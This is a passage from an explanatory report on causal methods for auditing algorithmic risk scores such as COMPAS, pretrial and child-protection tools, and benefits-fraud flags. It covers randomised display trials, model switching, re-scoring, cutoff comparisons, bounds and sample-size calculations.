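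Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS meets one well-known definition of counterfactual fairness with respect to race. They also write that a non-Black person's chance of a high score would have been 23% to 27% higher had they been Black, "solely through the spurious paths". These statements are inconsistent, because a spurious effect is the part of the gap that changing someone's race would *not* produce. Their argument that the gap may still be unfair is stronger, since a tool could infer a detail such as someone's postcode and penalise them for it. They also warn that another algorithm might learn a slightly different causal diagram. An arrow from race to prior arrests would be enough to allow an indirect effect, and their own introductory example includes such an arrow.

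The results for age and sex are less certain. In the main analysis, being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score by between 0 and 24 percentage points. But another measure suggests that being over 30 would raise the chance for younger defendants with more than two prior arrests.

### Treatments that a court can change

Other researchers have avoided the problem by treating race as a characteristic and studying the effect of a decision. *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (Kim and Zubizarreta, 2023) uses release before trial as the treatment and rearrest within two years as the outcome. Kim and Zubizarreta used data on more than 5,000 Black and white defendants to find the release policy with the fewest rearrests.

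Without a fairness constraint, their policy had an estimated rearrest rate of 27%, and the shares of Black and white defendants it would release differed by 32 percentage points. Requiring equal average effects for the two groups reduced that difference to 9 points and raised the rearrest rate to 34%, an increase they call small. Three other unconstrained methods gave rearrest rates between 25% and 33%, so the choice of method affected the rearrest rate about as much as the fairness constraint did.

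All these figures assume unconfoundedness given race, age, sex and prior arrests, but judges also know other things, such as the current charge. If they jail the people they consider most dangerous, release will look safer than it is. People who are jailed also have less time in which to be rearrested, which makes detention look more effective at preventing crime.

The data on reoffending also has an error. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that when ProPublica built its two-year files, it applied the two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. Studies that use those files without correcting them have too many reoffenders. The error does not affect studies of the scores alone.

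In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2021) used a causal forest to estimate how a COMPAS score above 4 affects time in jail. They controlled for race, sex, age, juvenile and adult records, and the charge. They then calculated the average number of days in jail under three sets of scores.

| Scores | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
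| As issued | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| One point lower for Black defendants, one higher for white | 49 | 37 | 12 |
| Perfect prediction of who reoffends | 66 | 43 | 23 |

Perfect prediction would remove every error that ProPublica counted, but it would leave the racial gap in jail time almost unchanged. This result is useful for an audit of consequences, but it also depends on unconfoundedness, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

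The forest also shows how an average effect can mislead when someone applies it to one person. Its estimated effects on jail time for individual defendants ranged from roughly 70 to 90 days. Average jail time was 44 days, and the middle half of defendants fell within a 25-day range, so at least three quarters spent less than 75 days in jail. For many people with high scores, an effect of 80 days would be longer than their whole stay.

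### What a claim about one defendant would need

Suppose a lawyer wants to show that race raised a client's score from 4 (low risk) to 5 (medium risk). If the claim is that COMPAS scores the same answers differently by race, the lawyer needs access to the tool to change the relevant field and recalculate the score. This test doesn't require estimating anything from other defendants.

A lawyer who claims that the client's record would have been shorter had the police perceived the client differently needs evidence about that record as well as access to the tool. The evidence could include which arrests came from street searches in heavily policed areas and whether any led to a conviction. The lawyer could then remove the doubtful arrests and recalculate the score.

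A forest estimates the average effect for people with similar records. This estimate cannot replace either kind of evidence, because very different mixes of individual effects can have the same average, as they could for claimants like Ines.

### Which findings survive a change of method

Black defendants in Broward County got higher COMPAS scores on average. This is true in every study and requires no causal assumption. The gap remains in comparisons of people of similar age, sex and marital status, whether made by weighting, matching or a causal forest. However, its size varies by half between methods, and the supervision level makes all the estimates hard to interpret.

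Whether race caused the gap depends on the model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that race causes higher scores, while Rho and colleagues find no causal effect. Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about arrests and hidden causes. An earlier matching study, *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (Khademi and Honavar, 2019), reported strong evidence of racial bias that withstood a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding. Such an analysis tests how a missing control would affect the result, but it can't show whether prior arrests should be a control.

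The claim that AI makes the bias worse is also about a logistic regression that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained to imitate COMPAS scores, not about COMPAS itself. Black defendants were 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no labels can produce such an increase by itself. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had high scores, a model that used only group membership would label everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

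Whether a COMPAS score means the same thing for Black and white defendants depends on how long researchers follow them. Han and colleagues found no detectable racial difference in rearrests early in the follow-up period among people with the same risk rating. After about nine months, a difference appeared in the low-risk group, and it remained when the researchers compared people with identical scores.

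## Audit designs that do not rely on individual estimates

The COMPAS studies all used existing scores and decisions. An auditor who can change what staff see or what data the system receives can rely on fewer assumptions. An auditor who has only old records can still study questions that can be settled with those records. None of the designs in the table can show how a flag affected a particular claimant.

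| Design | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Show staff the output in a random half of cases | What does the tool do to decisions and outcomes on average? | Control over what staff see |
| Show one of two models' scores at random | Do decisions depend on the choice of model? | Two comparable models and control over the display |
| Re-run the scorer with changed inputs | Did a recorded field change this person's score? | Ability to submit records |
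| Compare people on either side of a cutoff | What does a flag do to people near the cutoff? | Stored scores, the cutoff and outcomes |
| Calculate bounds using older data | Do people in need get help at equal rates? | Records from before and after the help existed |
| Estimate effects in groups named in advance | Does a flag harm one group more than another? | Ideally a trial, with many people in each group |

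### Showing the output in half of cases

In the Dane County trial, seeing the pretrial risk score moved judges' decisions towards its recommendations. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) give the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, the court released 45% without asking for money when it saw the score and 58% when it did not. But the rate of new criminal activity did not change significantly; it was 28% across all cases with the score and 27% across those without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

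Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. An interim analysis of 1,891 cases covered around 40% of the trial, so the full trial probably had about 4,700 cases. A 95% interval for the difference in new crime would then run from roughly −1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

They suggest that the score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, that bail may rarely change what people do, or both. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released without bail but not if the court set it. That figure depends on how the same person would behave in both situations, so estimating it requires assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee.

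The interim analysis, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the score made decisions more accurate. Selective labels make this difficult, because nobody knows whether a person who got cash bail would have offended if released without it. But randomisation makes the share of people who would *not* have offended the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. Those people either got released or got needless bail:

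$$\Pr(\text{would not offend})=\Pr(\text{released, no offence})+\Pr(\text{needless bail}).$$

If 56% of cases without the score end in release and no offence, compared with 54% of cases with it, the score must have led to needless bail in an extra 2% of cases. The total amount of needless bail is still unknown. The method assumes that the score affects the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

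Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate. They also calculated bounds on how the score's recommendations would have performed without a judge, and found that following them would have led to more needless bail. However, Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?* that the interim data come from only one judge.

Grimon and Mills ran a trial with about 170 social workers in a Colorado county, where teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The researchers randomised by household whether a team could see the scores. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the scores in at least 73% of the cases where they were assigned to see them.

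| Outcome | Effect of access to the scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | −60% | 0.004 |

These results are promising but fragile. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit before seeing the results, but had not decided how to combine them, and simply counting the visits gave a p-value of 0.100. They also had not planned the comparison of the worst 1%.

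The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect. Notes from team discussions suggest that the tool freed workers from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

A trial like this can understate a tool's effect if staff learn from the scores and apply what they learned to cases whose scores they cannot see. It also estimates the effect of staff having the tool, which differs from the effect of flagging a claimant. The benefits agency could find no average effect of access because flags harm some claimants and help others.

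### Showing one of two models' scores

Equally accurate models often disagree about the same person. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment at a selective American university to test whether such disagreements affect decisions. They trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years. Both models scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and they gave different scores to 73.2% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it.

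When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the decisions were largely insensitive to the choice of model, and note that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would be nearly a quarter of their chance of admission. The difference between the scores was also often small. In 45% of these cases they were only one step apart, which made the test a mild one.

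The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, a tool whose scores differ more could still influence decisions.

The design avoids the ethical problem of scoring some applicants with a model known to be worse. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) also suggests switching randomly between two vetted algorithms in high-stakes areas such as medicine, where randomising the treatment itself is often unacceptable.

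Switching models is even more informative when the output takes effect without a human decision. Suppose two models agree about 18,000 of 20,000 claims and disagree about whether to flag the other 2,000. If a coin toss chooses the model for each claim, about 1,000 of those 2,000 claims are flagged at random. Comparing their outcomes with those of the other 1,000 or so gives an estimate of the average effect of a flag among the 2,000, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This works even if each model uses a strict cutoff, but it provides no information about the effect of a flag on the 18,000 claims where the models agree.

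The auditor can test a new rule on the same data before anyone uses it. Enouen and colleagues call this a mock experiment. The auditor keeps only the claims where the coin toss gave the same decision as the new rule would have, and looks at their outcomes.

### Re-running the scorer

Suppose a system flags a 58-year-old claimant who scores 72, above the cutoff of 70. An auditor resubmits the same record with the age changed to 35, and the score drops to 66. The auditor then knows, without having to estimate, that the recorded age decided whether this claimant got a flag.

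Barach (2026) applies this test to every decision a hiring system makes in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The method replaces a candidate's protected attributes, and fields closely related to them, with those of the most favoured group. If $s$ is the score, $x$ the original record and $x'$ the changed one, the shift is

$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x').$$

The method flags a decision for human attention if the two scores fall on different sides of the cutoff. It needs two queries per decision and no access to the system's code.

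On American census data, with high income standing in for a successful application, the size of the shift separated changed decisions from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.963 (an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is less impressive than it looks because the re-scoring defines which decisions changed, so an auditor who has done it already knows which ones they are.

Auditors might instead measure the share of a score's explanation that comes from protected attributes. This measure had an AUC of 0.265, worse than chance, because it leaves out how close a person is to the cutoff. For example, age may make up most of the explanation for a candidate's score even when the candidate would have failed at any age.

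The test misses the effect of any related field that the auditor leaves unchanged. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the gap in selection rates narrowed but still failed the usual American legal standard, partly because fields such as education also differed between groups. If a system built on a language model, like ACC's, gives different answers to the same input, the auditor has to submit each version of the record many times and compare averages, or fix the settings so that the output does not vary. Ben-Michael and colleagues fixed the settings when they tested a language model on bail cases.

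Re-running a scorer also does not show how people respond to the score. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Kentucky's bail reform, which gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A tool could pass every re-scoring test and still have this effect. The test also cannot show whether the 58-year-old lost any payments because of the flag.

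### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

If the agency flags every claim that scores 70 or more, claimants who score 69 and 70 should be nearly alike apart from the flag. In the earlier example of a strict cutoff, the interruption rate was 13% just below 70 and 23% at 70. This 10-percentage-point jump is the effect of a flag on claimants at the cutoff, and an auditor can estimate it without guessing about claimants who score 90. With 200 claimants on each side of the cutoff, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points.

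Liu and colleagues point out that the design may require agencies to collect extra data, because many do not keep the scores their systems produced. Some systems also produce too few different scores. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a small decision tree that sorts everyone into three groups. With only three possible scores, there may be nobody just below the cutoff.

A cutoff comparison can mislead if something else also changes at the same score. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) studied a Wikipedia tool that flags edits likely to be damaging. Editors have little control over their scores, which helps a cutoff comparison. On some language editions, however, bots automatically undo edits that cross the highest threshold, so a comparison there would combine the effects of the flag and the bots.

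Cutoff comparisons can also go wrong when a system keeps updating its scores. Hospitals, for example, recalculate a patient's risk throughout a stay and send an alert whenever it crosses a threshold. An analyst might compare patients whose highest score was just above the threshold with those whose highest score was just below. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows that this comparison can reverse the apparent effect, because an early alert changes a patient's care, which in turn changes their later scores.

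In one constructed example, each patient gets two scores. Among patients who receive an early alert, the alert lowers the second score for half and raises it for the other half.

| Highest score | Risk without any alert | Risk as observed |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 35% | 35% |
| Just above the threshold | 40% | 36% |

The alert reduces everyone's risk by 4 percentage points, but the comparison shows a 1-point increase because patients just above the threshold were sicker to begin with. They include people whose second score would have been very high without the alert, while some healthier people are missing because their second score rose after the alert.

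Comparing patients even closer to the threshold does not help. The usual check for this design tests for a jump in the number of people at the threshold, and it finds none here because the numbers on both sides are equal. The check would be more useful if alerts could move scores in only one direction, because the bias in a yes-or-no outcome could then not exceed the relative size of the jump.

A better approach uses each patient's first score, which no alert has affected. Some patients just below the threshold will get an alert later, so the auditor divides the jump in outcomes at the threshold by the jump in the share of patients who ever got an alert. Hait shows that this recovers the true effect if early and late alerts work equally well. A benefits agency that rescores claims every month should therefore keep the first score as well as the latest.

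### Bounds from data that predate the treatment

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether patients who would die without a drug are equally likely to receive it whatever their race. Nobody can identify those patients once treatment has begun, because doctors may have chosen whom to treat using information missing from the records. But records from before the drug existed show how often patients with each set of recorded characteristics died without it.

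Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without the drug and doctors treat 50. At worst, those 50 include all 10 patients who would have survived anyway, so at least 40 of the 90 in need got the drug. At most, 50 of them did. The treatment rate among patients in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, however doctors chose. If $r$ is the risk of death without treatment and $t$ is the share treated, the rate lies between

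$$\max\Bigl(0,\frac{t+r-1}{r}\Bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Bigl(1,\frac{t}{r}\Bigr).$$

When 30% of patients are treated and 30% would die without treatment, these bounds run from 0% to 100%. More detailed records can narrow them. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are frail, and 27 of those 30 would die without the drug, while 24 get it. Of the other 70, three would die without the drug and six get it. Then between 21 and 24 of the frail patients in need get the drug, and between zero and three of the other patients in need do. In total, 21 to 27 of the 30 patients in need get it, or 70% to 90%.

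Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a drug for covid-19, using American health records. Few patients would have died without the drug, and more received it than would have died, so the bounds were uninformative. The researchers then limited hidden confounding by assuming that, among patients with the same record, the probability of treatment differs by at most a factor of γ between those who would die untreated and those who would not.

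With this limit, Black patients in need were less likely to get the drug than white patients in need for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients in need for any γ up to 1.21. For comparison, having diabetes changed the probability of treatment by a factor of up to 1.09. The finding about Black and white patients therefore holds even if a hidden factor affects treatment as much as diabetes does, but the margin is small. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looked could easily have a larger effect on treatment.

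The method also assumes that the risk without treatment stayed the same for patients with the same record. This assumption is hard to meet in a pandemic, when new variants and growing immunity can change the risk within months.

A benefits auditor could similarly use older data. The log contains no unflagged claimants with a score of 90, but the auditor could score claims from before the tool existed and see how many claimants with that score lost payments. If 27% did, the same share as among flagged claimants with that score today, that would suggest flags have no effect at that score. The comparison fails if the agency's other practices have changed. For example, if much of the rise in ACC's suspension letters came before the trial of its tool, older ACC claims would be a poor guide to what would happen now without the tool.

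### How many people a group comparison needs

To find out whether flags harm one group more than another, an auditor can name a few groups in advance and estimate the effect in each. This avoids searching through thousands of estimates, but it still takes a lot of data.

Suppose an agency flags claims at random, and about 30% of flagged and 20% of unflagged claimants lose payments. With $n$ flagged and $n$ unflagged people in each of two groups, the variance of the estimated difference between the groups' effects is

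$$\frac{2(0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.8)}{n}=\frac{0.74}{n}.$$

To detect a true difference of 5 percentage points with 80% power at the 5% significance level, that difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times0.74}{0.05^2}\approx2{,}320,$$

or about 9,300 people in all. (The earlier figure of 8,000 for a similar comparison assumed slightly less noisy outcomes.)

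Few audits have this much data. The table shows the smallest difference in effect between two groups that each trial could detect with 80% power if its outcomes were as common as in this example.

| Trial | Groups compared | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection, 4,681 children | Girls and boys | 7 points |
| Child protection, 4,681 children | Black children (170) and all others | 19 points |
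| Dane County interim data, 1,891 cases | White and non-white arrestees | 11 points |
| Dane County interim data, 1,891 cases | Non-white women (8%) and all others | 20 points |

The figures for the child-protection trial are optimistic because they treat siblings as independent. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, detecting a 5-point difference between it and everyone else would take about 49,000 people. Testing several groups takes even more. An auditor who makes five comparisons, each at a 1% significance level to limit false alarms, needs about 50% more people.

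Grimon and Mills show how easily estimates for small groups can mislead. They estimate that access to the scores reduced gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a joint test with a p-value below 0.01, which the researchers later traced to an error in their use of a software command. They now advise particular caution about the results for Black children.

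An auditor can reduce the noise by adjusting for characteristics that predict the outcome. If these characteristics explain 20% of the variation in who loses payments, the auditor needs about 20% fewer people for the comparison. Combining data from several agencies or years also helps if the tool has not changed.

### Using conditional estimates to choose what to test

Auditors cannot name every important group in advance, but a causal forest can suggest others, which they can then test on data from new people.

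Suppose a forest fitted to one trial gives the highest estimates to claimants whose earnings vary by more than 20%. The auditor writes down the definition of this group before a second trial of 9,600 claims, half of them from the group. In the second trial, flags raise the risk of an interruption by 13 percentage points for the group and 7 points for other claimants. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.6 to 9.4. The result for the worst 1% of children should be followed up in the same way.

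If an auditor does publish conditional estimates, readers need enough information to judge whether the differences are real:

- The report should show whether the estimates beat two simple baselines on trial data not used for fitting: no effect for anyone, and the same average effect for everyone.
- It should give the range of each published estimate, not just of the average effect, over at least 20 random seeds.
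- It should include results from two or three rival models chosen in advance, and show how often they disagree about which people are most affected.
- It should give the calibration slope on new data with a confidence interval, so that readers can see whether the differences are exaggerated.
- If the data come from a log, it should state how much hidden confounding would overturn the finding and compare that with the influence of recorded characteristics.
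- It should list every group and outcome that the auditor tested, and mark the ones chosen after seeing the data.
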